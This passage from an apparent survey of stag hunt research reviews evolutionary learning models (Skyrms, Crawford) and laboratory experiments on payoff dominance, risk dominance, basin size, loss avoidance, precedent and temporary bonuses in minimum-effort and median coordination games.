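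Partner choice should therefore help cooperation most where people can easily leave a partner but are slow to change their habits, for instance because a new kind of hunting takes a long time to learn. It should help little where an employer or a small village determines whom people deal with. Skyrms cites an experiment by Page, Putterman and Unel as evidence that real cooperators learn to associate with one another, and benefit from it, when they have the chance and enough information.

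### Divided groups and central players

Even when people change partners quickly, cooperation takes over only if they copy those who do well. Skyrms considers what happens if they instead choose the best reply to their last partner. Once people have sorted into groups, everyone's last partner hunted the same animal they did, so nobody has a reason to change. The population stays divided into two groups that never meet, with stag hunters earning 4 each and hare hunters 3, and both equilibria persist.

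In another of Skyrms's examples, nobody chooses partners. A central player, the Huntsman, hunts in pairs with each of the others, who hunt only with him. Everyone chooses the best reply to what their partners did last, but the Huntsman reconsiders much less often. Each player also has a small chance of switching spontaneously.

If everybody is hunting hare and the Huntsman happens to switch to stag, the others follow because he is their only partner, and everyone will probably be hunting stag within two rounds. A switch in the other direction spreads just as fast, so the population spends about half its time in each equilibrium, even though hare hunting is risk-dominant. One mistake by the Huntsman is enough to end mutual defection here, whereas it took about 75 simultaneous mistakes in a population of 100 that meets at random.

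The Huntsman's patience keeps him hunting stag long enough for the others to join him. Skyrms adapted the example from Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts. In their version the central player is not patient, and the population hunts stag for a smaller but still substantial share of the time. The model fits groups that follow one person's lead, and nothing in it protects such a group if that person loses confidence.

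### How early chance becomes permanent

Chance can also decide the outcome in a group with no central player and no choice of partners. Crawford's *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (1997) illustrates this with a series of faculty meetings that cannot start until everyone has arrived. Everyone wants to start on time, but nobody wants to wait. Because the members can't predict each other exactly, somebody always comes late, and the others come later next time. Eventually they learn to predict each other's arrival, but by then they have settled on a time later than any of them wanted.

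Crawford built his model to explain experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which people repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7. In most of these games, players did best by matching a group result, either the lowest effort or the median, and everyone earned more if all matched at a higher level. Such a game resembles a stag hunt with seven equilibria instead of two. In the model, players' first choices vary at random around an average. After that, each player chooses

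new effort = β × last group result + (1 − β) × own last effort + a random shock.

The number β, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how strongly people respond to the last result. The shocks represent differences in how players expect others to behave, and they shrink as players gain experience.

Suppose the lowest effort in a group determines the group's result and is currently 4. Without shocks, players above 4 would come down towards it, nobody would go below it, and the result would stay at 4. If a shock leads one player to choose 3, the others start adjusting towards 3. The group can remain at the lower level long after the shocks have died away, because everyone now expects it.

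Shocks push some games in a predictable direction. The lowest of 15 varied choices is usually well below their average, so uncertainty drags the group down when the lowest effort counts. When the median counts, shocks are as likely to raise the result as to lower it. Crawford approximates the average long-run effort as

average first effort + μ × β × S,

where S is the spread of players' choices (their standard deviation) added up over all rounds. The number μ is the average distance of the group result from the middle of the choices, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for the median and −1.74 for the lowest of 15.

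For large groups in which the lowest effort counted, Crawford estimated an average first effort of 5.45, a β of 0.25 and an S of at least 10. With S at 10, the formula gives 5.45 − 1.74 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.10, close to the lowest possible effort. For three games in which the median counted, the expected long-run effort equalled the average first effort, but individual groups could rise above or fall below it. In the estimated model, the first-round median accounted for 46%, 58% and 81% of the variation in where groups ended up, and the influence of later rounds declined rapidly.

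In Crawford's account, the structure of the game therefore still matters, because it determines which way uncertainty pushes a group. He disagrees with the theorists of rare mistakes about whether the uncertainty lasts. If random behaviour never dies out, a group's early history eventually stops mattering, but if the randomness fades quickly enough, the group settles permanently on one equilibrium. Crawford thinks perpetual randomness makes sense only where new uncertainty keeps arising or people keep joining and leaving, so his model suits a stable committee better than a town with a changing population.

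### Fixed rules and unexplained beginnings

All these models assume a rule for how people learn, and a small change in the rule can reverse the result. The replicator equation normally assumes that people compare themselves with someone they have not just played. Hauert and Miękisz assume instead that they have just played each other, so a stag hunter who compares himself with a hare hunter has had at least one failed hunt. If each person has ten partners, this raises the threshold in Skyrms's game from 0.75 to 0.83, and the group that started with 80% cooperators ends up defecting. With four partners or fewer, every mixed group ends up defecting.

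A different rule can favour cooperation. In *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025) study players who imagine trying each choice once and take the one that turns out better. These players reach cooperation unless they begin certain that their partner will defect, whereas players who choose the best reply to their beliefs can reach either outcome. But Das Bairagya and Chakraborty also change the payoffs by assuming that people care so much about their reputation that defecting on a cooperator is the worst outcome. With Skyrms's payoffs, a player following the same rule would choose stag only if his imagined partner did, which would happen with probability x, so the share of cooperators would tend neither to rise nor to fall.

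Crawford criticises simple evolutionary models for taking a group's initial state as given, even though it is the main determinant of the outcome. His earlier paper, *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991), found that evolutionary theory predicted the experimental results surprisingly well. Even then, he thought a full explanation had to recognise that small groups of people learn differently from how large animal populations evolve.

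He estimates both the first choices and the learning rule from data. He argues that theory alone cannot supply them, because players with the same information and payoffs can still hold different beliefs. The estimated model gives the probability of each outcome rather than predicting a single one, and it closely reproduces the experimental results. However, it can predict little about a game until someone has observed how people play that game or a similar one.

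Skyrms concedes that the stability of cooperation does not explain how it began. He argues that a few cooperators can be enough to start it if they recognise each other by a signal, form a cluster that a wider circle of people can see and copy, or learn to seek each other out. He also reports that the result about choosing partners holds under various changes to the learning rule. But his simulations with Pemantle usually ended in hare hunting when people switched strategies quickly or were slow to change partners.

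The reply also assumes that a few cooperators already exist. If everyone in Skyrms and Pemantle's group began as a hare hunter, there would be no stag hunter to copy. Cooperation can be hard to start from that point. In the computer simulations in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, robots evolved in a world that contained only hares before the experimenters added stags. Cooperative stag hunting then evolved in only one of 30 runs, and stags made up less than 30% of the catch in that run.

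## What people choose when the payoffs change

People who followed payoff dominance would cooperate in every assurance game, while those who followed risk dominance would cooperate only when the threshold belief p* was below one half. Experimenters can test both predictions by varying the payoffs, as long as players change partners often and cannot talk to each other.

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim ran the broadest test in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2020). They pooled the raw data from eight earlier experiments, in which 970 people played 18 different stag hunts, then ran a new experiment in which each person played 16 stag hunts at once.

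### Putting different games on one scale

To compare games that pay in different units, Dal Bó and colleagues subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual defection is then worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, and two numbers describe everything else:

Λ = (R − T) / (R − P)

λ = (P − S) / (R − P).

Λ is the loss from defecting against a cooperator, and λ is the loss from cooperating with a defector, both divided by R − P. Cooperation's basin of attraction has size Λ / (Λ + λ), and p* is the remainder, λ / (Λ + λ).

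Skyrms's game has Λ = 1 and λ = 3. The game with R = 10, T = 9, P = 3 and S = 0 has Λ = 1/7 and λ = 3/7. Both games have a basin of 1/4, but a mistake in the second loses a player much less relative to what the players could gain together.

In one game from the new experiment, R = 90, S = 20, T = 45 and P = 60. A player who defects on a cooperator loses 45, and one who cooperates with a defector loses 40. Dividing each loss by R − P = 30 gives Λ = 1.5 and λ = 1.33. The basin is 1.5 / 2.83 = 0.53, so p* is 0.47. Mutual cooperation is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, so people should cooperate by either criterion.

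### The eight earlier experiments

Most of the earlier games were unfavourable to cooperation, with defection risk-dominant in 14 of the 18 and cooperation in only two. By the eighth period, the last that all the experiments reached, nobody was cooperating in two of the games that Clark and colleagues used. Payoff dominance therefore fails as a general prediction.

Risk dominance predicts choices better, but only when it favors cooperation. In the two games where cooperation was risk-dominant, 96% and 100% of people cooperated in the eighth period. Where defection was risk-dominant, the cooperation rate ranged from 0% to 90%. In games with the same Λ and λ as Skyrms's, 56% cooperated overall, but in some sessions everyone did and in others nobody did.

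Basin size explains some of this variation. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that in the eighth period, a 0.1 increase in basin size was associated with about 18 percentage points more cooperation. After controlling for basin size, they detected no further effect of which equilibrium was risk-dominant. This pattern seems to have emerged only with experience, since basin size had no clear effect in the first period.

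These data are not enough to determine how much basin size matters, because 72% of the games had a basin size between 1/5 and 1/3. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how often the same two people met.

### Sixteen games at once

The new experiment avoided both problems. Seventy students at Brown University saw 16 games on one screen. All the games had R = 90 and P = 60, but T and S each took four values. In each of 15 periods, the students made a choice in every game against a new partner. The experimenters paid each student for one game in one period, chosen at random.

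Average cooperation fell from 61% in the first period to 51% in the fifteenth, and the differences between games grew. This is how many people cooperated in the last period, with p* in brackets.

| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 85** | 50% (0.80) | 21% (0.86) | 11% (0.89) | 9% (0.91) |
| **T = 65** | 84% (0.44) | 36% (0.55) | 20% (0.62) | 10% (0.67) |
| **T = 45** | 96% (0.31) | 80% (0.40) | 40% (0.47) | 19% (0.53) |
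| **T = 25** | 97% (0.24) | 96% (0.32) | 91% (0.38) | 57% (0.43) |

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance fully explains these cooperation rates. Payoff dominance predicts a rate close to 100% in every game, while risk dominance predicts close to 100% in the eight games with p* below 0.5 and close to 0% in the rest. Cooperation ended at 40% in the game worked out above, with T = 45 and S = 20, although cooperation was risk-dominant. It ended at 50% in the game with T = 85 and S = 40, although defection was risk-dominant.

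Cooperation generally rises as p* falls, but not evenly. While p* was above one half, making defection risk-dominant, lowering it made little difference. Once p* was below one half and cooperation was risk-dominant, each further decrease raised cooperation steeply. Dal Bó and Fréchette had found the same pattern in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The response to p* therefore changed around one half in this experiment, but people did not switch from all defecting to all cooperating at that point.

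The results of the game with T = 45 and S = 20 also don't fit well with the idea that people simply learn the best reply. In the first period 59% cooperated, well above the 47% needed to make cooperating worthwhile against an average partner, yet cooperation still declined. Differences between the four sessions, which the average doesn't show, may be part of the explanation. In the game with T = 25 and S = 10, for example, cooperation passed 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

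Dislike of risk could explain why people cooperated less than risk dominance predicts. The formula for p* assumes that a player cares only about his average payoff, but someone who dislikes risk would need more confidence that the other player will cooperate before doing so himself. To test this explanation, Dal Bó and colleagues had another 70 students play for points that determined their chance of winning $35, so that 90 points gave a 90% chance. Because a player could only win the prize or miss it, he should have wanted the highest average number of points, whatever his attitude to risk. Cooperation rates differed clearly between the two groups in three of the 16 games at the start and in none by the end.

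### The same game on its own

Dal Bó and colleagues then gave two more groups of students only one game each, one with T = 45 and S = 30 and the other with T = 65 and S = 20. Both groups cooperated more than people who played the same game as one of 16, and the gap widened after the first period or two. Although defection was risk-dominant in the second game, cooperation rose with experience to a high level among students who played only that game. When it was one of 16 games, only 20% ended up cooperating.

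One possible reason is that 16 games are a lot to think about. To test this, the experimenters made the single games more complicated by adding three choices between cooperating and defecting. Behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that this kind of complexity isn't the reason.

People may instead have carried a choice over from one game to the next. In the first period, they cooperated more in a given game if the games beside it on the screen had larger basins, by about 2.5 percentage points for a 0.1 difference in those games' average basin. The effect was no longer statistically clear in the last period, so carry-over is at best part of the explanation.

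A game's payoffs are therefore not enough to predict how often people will cooperate. The direction of the effect is more dependable, since a larger basin went with more cooperation whether people played one game or many.

### The same threshold with different costs

If p* were all that mattered about the payoffs, people would behave the same way in any two games with the same p*. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) tested this with three games that all had a p* of 0.8. In each game, R was 45 and S was 0. The other payoffs and the results from the pooled data are as follows.

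| T | P | Gain from mutual cooperation (R − P) | Cooperated in period 1 | Cooperated in period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 33 | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 25 | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 5 | 53% | 31% |

The first row also includes people who played an equivalent game in a later experiment by Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen (2012).

Battalio and his colleagues were interested in what a wrong reply costs, which they called the optimization premium. For a player who gives his partner a probability p of cooperating, the better choice beats the worse one by

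(R − T + P − S) × |p − p*|.

Suppose 60% of people cooperate. Since this is below 80%, defecting is the best reply in all three games, but a cooperator gives up only 3 points in the first game, compared with 5 in the second and 10 in the third. Battalio and his colleagues found that when this premium was larger, people were more likely to choose the best reply and responded more to what had happened before. Cooperation began below 80% in every game, so the incentive was to defect, but it was weakest in the first game, where cooperators gave up the fewest points.

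The same reasoning helps explain the game in Dal Bó and colleagues' table in which half the players were still cooperating at a threshold of 0.8. With half of the others cooperating, a player could expect 65 from cooperating and 72.5 from defecting, so players had only a weak reason to stop cooperating.

Dubois and his colleagues objected that Battalio's games differ in another respect. In the first game, a defector gets 42 or 12 depending on his partner, so defecting is somewhat risky. In the third he gets 35 or 40, so defecting is very safe. They divided the spread of the payoffs from defecting by the spread from cooperating and called the result the riskiness ratio. It is 30/45 in the first game, 20/45 in the second and 5/45 in the third. Defection therefore becomes relatively safer across these games as the loss from a mistake grows, and either change could explain why cooperation falls.

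They separated the two in their own experiment. Lowering the riskiness ratio while keeping the premium the same sharply reduced cooperation. Raising the premium while keeping the ratio the same had no effect on how often people cooperated, although it made them respond more to best replies and past play, as Battalio had found. The two games in this second comparison have the same Λ and λ, so they differ only in their stakes.

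The riskiness ratio doesn't explain everything either. In Dal Bó and colleagues' table, the games with T = 65, S = 40 and T = 25, S = 10 have almost the same p*, but 84% cooperated in the first and 57% in the second. The ratio is 0.10 in the first and 0.44 in the second, so we would expect more cooperation in the second. Neighbouring games on the screen may have distorted the comparison, though.

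The size of R − P relative to the two possible losses could explain both sets of results. This relative size is larger in the first of the two games than in the second, and it shrinks from row to row in Battalio's experiment. R − P does not change a player's best reply to a fixed belief, but a large gain from mutual cooperation may make him more hopeful that his partner will cooperate too. If so, R − P influences choices by changing beliefs, which the formula for p* takes as given.

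Comparisons between laboratories are less reliable. Cooper's game, which Clark and others also used, falls between Battalio's second and third games on this measure and has the same p* of 0.8. Yet only 13% of people cooperated in it by the eighth period, a smaller share than in any of Battalio's games. Battalio's participants played 75 periods in groups of eight, so any two in a group could expect to meet about eleven times, whereas pairs in Cooper's experiment met twice. Dal Bó and colleagues found more cooperation at this threshold in experiments where the same pairs expected to meet more often.

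### Payoffs that vary from period to period

Most of these experiments repeated a fixed game. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) instead used a series of stag hunts, changing the payoffs slightly each period, along with the position of the two choices on the screen, so that people could not just keep choosing the top row. At the time, economists generally expected people who repeatedly played a fixed stag hunt to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. Rankin and his colleagues found unusually high cooperation, and groups that settled on a convention chose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. A later experiment that Van Huyck also worked on reproduced the result.

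One explanation is that people facing a series of similar games look for a rule that covers all of them, such as "do whatever is best if we both do it." This rule still works when the numbers and labels change, unlike a habit of choosing one particular button.

The result conflicts with the theory of global games, which also starts from payoffs that vary but predicts the risk-dominant equilibrium. However, that prediction depends on each player observing the payoffs with a small private error, and Rankin's players saw them exactly. Van Huyck and two other colleagues later tested both conditions. Groups of eight played for 100 periods, and the value of the safe choice changed each period. Some groups learned the exact value, while in others each member got only a private estimate.

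On the scale of the forest example, where a share of the stag is worth 4, global games theory predicts that people will switch to hare when a hare is worth 2, and payoff dominance predicts that they will switch at 4. In both versions, people switched much closer to 4. The most common exact rule, which 19% of people followed, was to cooperate whenever a hare was worth less than 4. The next most common switching points were 3.5 and 3. Individuals' switching points ranged from about 2.4 to 4 with exact information and from about 1.9 to 4.1 with private estimates, so a few people in the latter version behaved roughly as global games theory predicts.

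Private information therefore made little difference, although in theory it should have changed the outcome. But Van Huyck and his colleagues warned against treating this as general evidence for payoff dominance. Each person's payoff was the average from playing all seven others, which is less risky than playing one stranger, and this and other features of the design may have helped people reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. People's written comments afterwards also suggest that few had started from any principle of equilibrium selection. In the group that reached the best rule, people had begun with something closer to wishful thinking. In less successful groups, many began cautiously, and the more hopeful members gave up when the others did not follow.

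### Choosing in a hurry

If people have to reason their way to the better equilibrium, time to think should help them. *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* (Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 185 students in Rome. Each student played four stag hunts with different partners and learned no results until the end. About half had ten seconds for each choice, and the rest had as long as they liked.

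People under time pressure cooperated in 62.85% of choices, compared with 52.32% for the others. Random choices by flustered people cannot explain the difference, because they would have brought the rate closer to 50%. Missing data might explain some of it, because the analysis left out 29 choices that the hurried group failed to make in time. If all 29 had been defections, the group's cooperation rate would have been about 58%. Belloc and colleagues report that a check on these missing choices did not change their conclusion.

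Their explanation is that people in a hurry fall back on habits from everyday life, where cooperating in situations like a stag hunt may usually be the better choice. With more time, they consider the particular game and are less sure. This is one of several interpretations, since the experiment did not measure habits. Ten seconds is also long enough for some thought, and people without a limit took only about 17 seconds on average. Even so, the result does not support the idea that thinking longer leads people to the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

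People also cooperated more in this experiment when the basin was larger. The basins were 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/8, and each increase of 1/8 went with about 13 percentage points more cooperation. People who described themselves as more willing to take risks also cooperated more, by about 10 points. This seems to conflict with Dal Bó and colleagues' lottery result, in which removing the usual reason for caution changed almost nothing. People who like risk may also be more willing to trust strangers, which paying in lottery tickets would not change.

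### Avoiding losses

Subtracting the same amount from all four payoffs leaves p*, Λ and λ unchanged. People may still react if the subtraction turns some gains into losses. *Loss avoidance during social interactions* (Kuper-Smith and Korn, 2025) distinguishes two ways this could happen. Under loss aversion, people give each unit lost more weight than a unit gained. Under loss avoidance, any loss carries the same extra penalty, regardless of its size.

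In Skyrms's game, a fixed penalty for losses can raise or lower the threshold for cooperation. Suppose that any loss feels worse by 1. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives R = 3, T = P = 2 and S = −1. Only a lone cooperator can lose, and that loss feels like −2, so the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.8. Subtracting 3.5 from the original payoffs instead gives R = 0.5, T = P = −0.5 and S = −3.5. Now only mutual cooperation avoids a loss. T and P feel like −1.5 and S like −4.5, so the threshold falls to 0.6.

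Kuper-Smith and Korn asked 603 people in Britain to make a choice in an online stag hunt, then repeated the experiment with another 603. Each person saw one version of the payoffs.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Only a lone cooperator could lose | 77% cooperated | 74% |
| Only mutual cooperation avoided a loss | 99% | 87% |
| All other versions | 86% | 82% |

The order matches what loss avoidance predicts, although in the second experiment only the difference between the first two rows was statistically clear. Loss aversion predicted the results poorly. It implies that cooperation should be lowest when R and T are gains and P and S are losses, but more people cooperated in that version than when the payoffs were all gains or all losses.

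These choices were hypothetical, which may be why cooperation was so high throughout. Kuper-Smith and Korn think it unlikely that real money would reverse the effect. Earlier paid stag hunt experiments also found signs of loss avoidance, though their designs could not rule out loss aversion. If the effect is real, the relevant threshold depends on how the outcomes feel to the player and can differ from the one an experimenter calculates from the money.

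### When players can raise the payoff themselves

In all these experiments, the experimenter set the payoffs. Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025), in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, let players change them. At Purdue University, 606 students played eight paid matches, each lasting three rounds with a new partner.

In each round, a student chose between an individual task, which paid 73 whatever the partner did, and a team task. At first, the team task paid 87 if both chose it and 17 to someone who chose it alone. The starting threshold was therefore 56/70, or 0.8, and with T equal to P the game was equivalent to Cooper's. Before choosing a task, each student could invest 15 points to raise the joint payoff of the team task for the rest of the match. The increase per investment was the same for both partners and varied between matches from 2 to 20 points. With an increase of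 20, one investment by each partner lowered the threshold from 0.80 to 0.51, and investing in every round lowered it to 0.29.

Students chose the team task 86% of the time and invested 65% of the time. They invested more when each investment added more, and less as fewer rounds remained in which to benefit. In 43% of matches, both partners always made the choices that maximised their joint earnings. In a quarter of matches, at least one partner chose the individual task at some point.

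Investing also seems to have worked as a signal to the partner. Students were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the team task if their partner had just invested. To isolate this effect, Gill and colleagues compared students who had made the same investment choice themselves, after the same history and with the same possible increase. They also considered two other explanations. If students were punishing partners who failed to invest, those who had invested themselves would probably have reacted more strongly, but they did not clearly do so. If students were only responding to the higher payoff, the effect would probably have been larger when an investment added more, but it was not.

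The remaining explanation is that investing signals an intention to cooperate. Unlike the promises in the experiments with messages, this signal costs 15 points. A student who plans to do the individual task in every round would waste those points and, because T equals P, would gain nothing by misleading his partner.

Some students were also more inclined to cooperate than others. Before the main experiment, everyone had played seven ordinary stag hunts without learning the results. Pairs whose members had cooperated more in those games, especially where the basin was large, were more likely to earn the maximum later. Pairs who were better at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes, a common test of how well someone understands what others think and feel, were also more likely to earn the maximum. Scores on a reasoning test had no clear effect on joint success.

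The starting payoffs cannot explain the gap between 86% here and 13% in Cooper's original game, because they are equivalent in the two games. Students in the newer experiment could raise the payoff, signal their intentions and respond to what the same partner had done in the previous round. Their instructions also used the name "team task", which may have encouraged them to choose it. We cannot tell from the experiment how much each of these differences contributed.

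## Whether groups stay in the pattern they begin with

If early behaviour determines where a group ends up, groups facing the same payoffs should settle at different levels and stay there. The best-known tests are the minimum-effort and median games of John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. Crawford built his model to explain their results.

### The minimum-effort game

In the game from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), each person chooses a whole number from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars,

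0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort.

Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. A person who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns $0.10.

A player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. Going higher loses 10 cents per step for no gain, while going lower saves 10 cents per step but loses 20 because it lowers the group's minimum. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same level, whichever of the seven it is, and each level pays everyone 10 cents more than the one below.

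Any two of these levels form an assurance game. If two players can choose only 7 (cooperate) or 1 (defect), then R = 1.30, S = 0.10 and T = P = 0.70, so p* is 0.60/1.20, or one half. Any other two levels give the same threshold, because p* is always the cost of one unit of effort divided by the value of raising the minimum by one unit. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, a player needs to be about 95% confident that each of the others will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice.

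Van Huyck and his colleagues ran the game with seven groups of 14 to 16 people. After the third round, the lowest effort was 1 in every group. Of 14 pairs that stayed together throughout, 12 reached an effort of 7. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of later experiments. The table gives the lowest effort in the fifth round.

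| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Pairs did well partly because they were small and partly because the partners stayed together. In *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) note that pairs in the 1990 study reached the best outcome only if they stayed together, not if people changed partners at random. A person with a lasting partner can accept a loss in an early round to show that he is willing to cooperate. Devetag and Ortmann cite a stag hunt experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton in which 60% of people made the risky choice in the first round when they would keep their partner, compared with 30% when they would not.

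In this game, only the worst outcome reliably lasted in large groups. The groups drifted down from where they began, as Crawford's model predicts, and did not recover once they had reached 1. In some sessions, Van Huyck and his colleagues removed the cost of effort for a few rounds. People soon chose high efforts, but despite this good precedent, the groups collapsed again when the cost returned.

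### The median game

The companion experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), had groups of nine and paid each person

0.60 + 0.10 × median effort − 0.05 × (median effort − own effort)².

If everyone chooses 7, each player again earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. The safest choice is 3, which guarantees at least $0.50. The median stayed where it had been in the first round, which Van Huyck and his colleagues called a "historical accident", and groups did not settle on 7 or 3.

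Crawford attributes the difference between the two games to chance variation, which lowers the minimum but not the median. Devetag and Ortmann point out that the payoffs differ too. The penalty for missing the median grows with the square of the distance, and large misses lead to actual losses, so people had an extra reason to stay close to the last result.

Whether a group stays in its pattern also depends on how much it stands to lose by trying something better. Devetag and Ortmann describe a later experiment in which Van Huyck, Battalio and Frederick Rankin let people choose among 101 effort levels and play twice as many rounds. When people tried small changes in effort, groups tended to move towards the better outcomes. Either the finer steps or the extra rounds could be responsible, since both changed at once.

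### Precedent or the people in the group?

A group that starts badly and doesn't improve may be following its own precedent, or its members may be cautious people who would choose the safe option whatever had happened before. Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, separated these explanations by assigning the precedent at random.

Al-Ubaydli's game had seven players. Cooperating paid $5 if the majority cooperated and $1 if it did not, while defecting always paid $3. In the ordinary version, six groups played two rounds and saw the majority choice after each. For a third round, he randomly split each group into two subgroups of three, leaving one person out. All six subgroups from cooperating groups had a cooperating majority, and none of the six from defecting groups did, a difference of 100 percentage points.

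In the other version, four of the seven players were computers. All four made the same randomly selected choice in the first two rounds, and the three people in each group knew this. The people then played the third round without the computers.

| First two rounds | Cooperating majority in round 3, people only | Cooperating majority in round 3, after computers set the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Majority cooperated | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
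| Majority defected | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 |

A precedent that arose by chance made a difference of only 30 points, and the evidence for even that is fairly weak (p = 0.08). Seven of the ten groups that started badly abandoned that pattern as soon as the computers were gone.

Al-Ubaydli thinks attitudes to risk explain part of the gap. Participants also chose between pairs of lotteries, and he used their choices to estimate a score for each person, which is 1 for someone indifferent to risk and lower for someone who dislikes it. In the all-human groups, people who cooperated in the first round averaged 0.67, compared with 0.52 for those who defected. Groups with many cautious members would tend to start and continue badly.

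But besides removing this sorting, the computers also kept people from learning much about one another. When a majority of people defect, the rest can reasonably expect them to defect again, whereas four computers that defect and then leave reveal little about the people who remain. Some of the missing 70 points may therefore be a real effect of precedent, working through what it reveals about others. Al-Ubaydli also grants that the computers' presence may have changed how people approached the game, and the all-human result comes from only six original groups, three with each outcome. The 30 points are best read as the effect of a history that tells people little about one another.

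### Carrying a pattern into another game

A strong habit of cooperating or defecting should survive a modest change in the payoffs. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, tested this with 140 students, who were matched randomly and anonymously within groups of ten. Only T changed, while R stayed at 20, S at 0 and P at 10. The game was a stag hunt when T was 10 (a threshold of 0.50) or 15 (a threshold of 0.67), and a prisoner's dilemma when T was 25 or 30.

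Each repeated game had a 5/6 chance of continuing after every round. This was high enough to make full cooperation an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma, because one defection could set off others until the whole group defected. Each group played about 30 rounds of one type of game, then about 30 of the other, and then returned to the first.

Cooperation changed with T, whichever game came first. Groups often reached full cooperation in the stag hunt, but never carried it into the prisoner's dilemma. Most groups that had been defecting in the prisoner's dilemma did not continue to defect in the stag hunt, though a few did. Before each repeated game, Duffy and Fehr asked most participants how many of the other nine would cooperate in the first round, and these beliefs also shifted sharply when the game changed. Participants seem to have expected one another to respond to the new payoffs.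 The screen showed the two games in different colours, so everyone could see that the game had changed and knew that the others could see it too.

Duffy and Fehr cite a conflicting experiment by Marc Knez and Colin Camerer, in which people who had coordinated well in a minimum-effort game later cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma had a fixed number of rounds, so the only equilibrium for selfish players was to defect. Success in the earlier game may have changed what people thought of their partners, which would fit the view that a precedent matters most when it is informative.

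Transfer between two coordination games is more common. *Coordination and Transfer* (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2017) describes a $5 bet that started the research. Van Huyck bet that a group that had learned to cooperate in a long series of stag hunts would also do well in a minimum-effort game, and Cooper bet that it would not. They tested this with two groups of eight. Both groups learned to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium in the stag hunts, then fell to the lowest effort in the minimum-effort game.

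Cooper won, but the two agreed that the test had been too hard. Even if 80% of people have learned to aim for the best equilibrium, there is only a 21% chance that the other seven members of a group of eight will all choose the highest effort.

In their full experiment, groups of eight played 75 stag hunts with varying payoffs, followed by 14 games in which each person chose a number and tried to match one of the other seven people's numbers, such as the lowest, third-lowest or highest. The rank they had to match changed at random. People with stag hunt experience chose higher numbers than people without it, and groups that had settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium chose the highest.

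People's early play in the stag hunts predicted little about their later choices, while what they had learned by the end predicted more. This is evidence against the idea that the groups differed only because they had different members, and it makes precedent look more important than it did in Al-Ubaydli's experiment.

Transferring experience between games can also do harm. In a comparison without any stag hunts, groups chose lower numbers when the position that counted kept changing than when it stayed fixed. People overestimated the relevance of their experience in quite different games, so bad results in the demanding games affected how they played the easy ones.

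### A temporary bonus

The hardest test of a bad precedent is to try to end it. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, formed "firms" of four participants who stayed together for 30 rounds. Each "employee" chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

200 − 5 × own effort + B × lowest effort in the firm,

where B was a bonus rate and 500 points were worth one dollar or euro. The threshold belief is 5/B. The last column below gives the confidence an employee needs in each of the three others if they choose independently.

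| Bonus rate | p* | Confidence needed in each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

All 58 firms began with ten rounds at a rate of 6, after which the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of them. Brandts and Cooper then raised the rate in 48 firms. Ten rounds later, the lowest effort had risen in 33 of them. Of the 38 firms where it had been 0, 15 now had all four employees choosing 40, while 11 were still at 0. In the ten firms whose rate stayed at 6, the lowest effort did not rise on average.

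The size of the bonus increase made no difference, although the thresholds suggest that it should have. Everyone reached an effort of 40 in 7 of the 24 failing firms that received the largest increase and in 8 of the 14 that received a smaller one. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the bonus works mainly as a shared signal to try again. Nearly everyone raised their effort a little at first, but firms did better in the end when more employees raised theirs by at least 20, which the others could then follow.

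To find out whether the improvement lasted, Brandts and Cooper cut the rate for the last ten rounds in some of the firms that had been receiving 14. Nine firms went down to 10, and their average minimum effort rose. Ten firms went back to 6. Of the eight that had climbed above 0 before the cut, four ended up lower and four kept or regained their level. Average effort fell sharply but stayed above where it had started. Brandts and Cooper see this as evidence that a temporary incentive can have a permanent effect. The effect lasted in about half of the firms that lost the whole increase, though the experiment followed them for only ten rounds after the cut.

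The rise had a slightly weaker effect when it came only after 20 rounds of low pay, because people who tried a high effort gave up sooner. Success also depended on employees seeing everyone's effort after each round, because a colleague's costly attempt at improvement can't encourage people who don't see it. Brandts and Cooper report from related work that recoveries were much rarer when people saw only the lowest effort.

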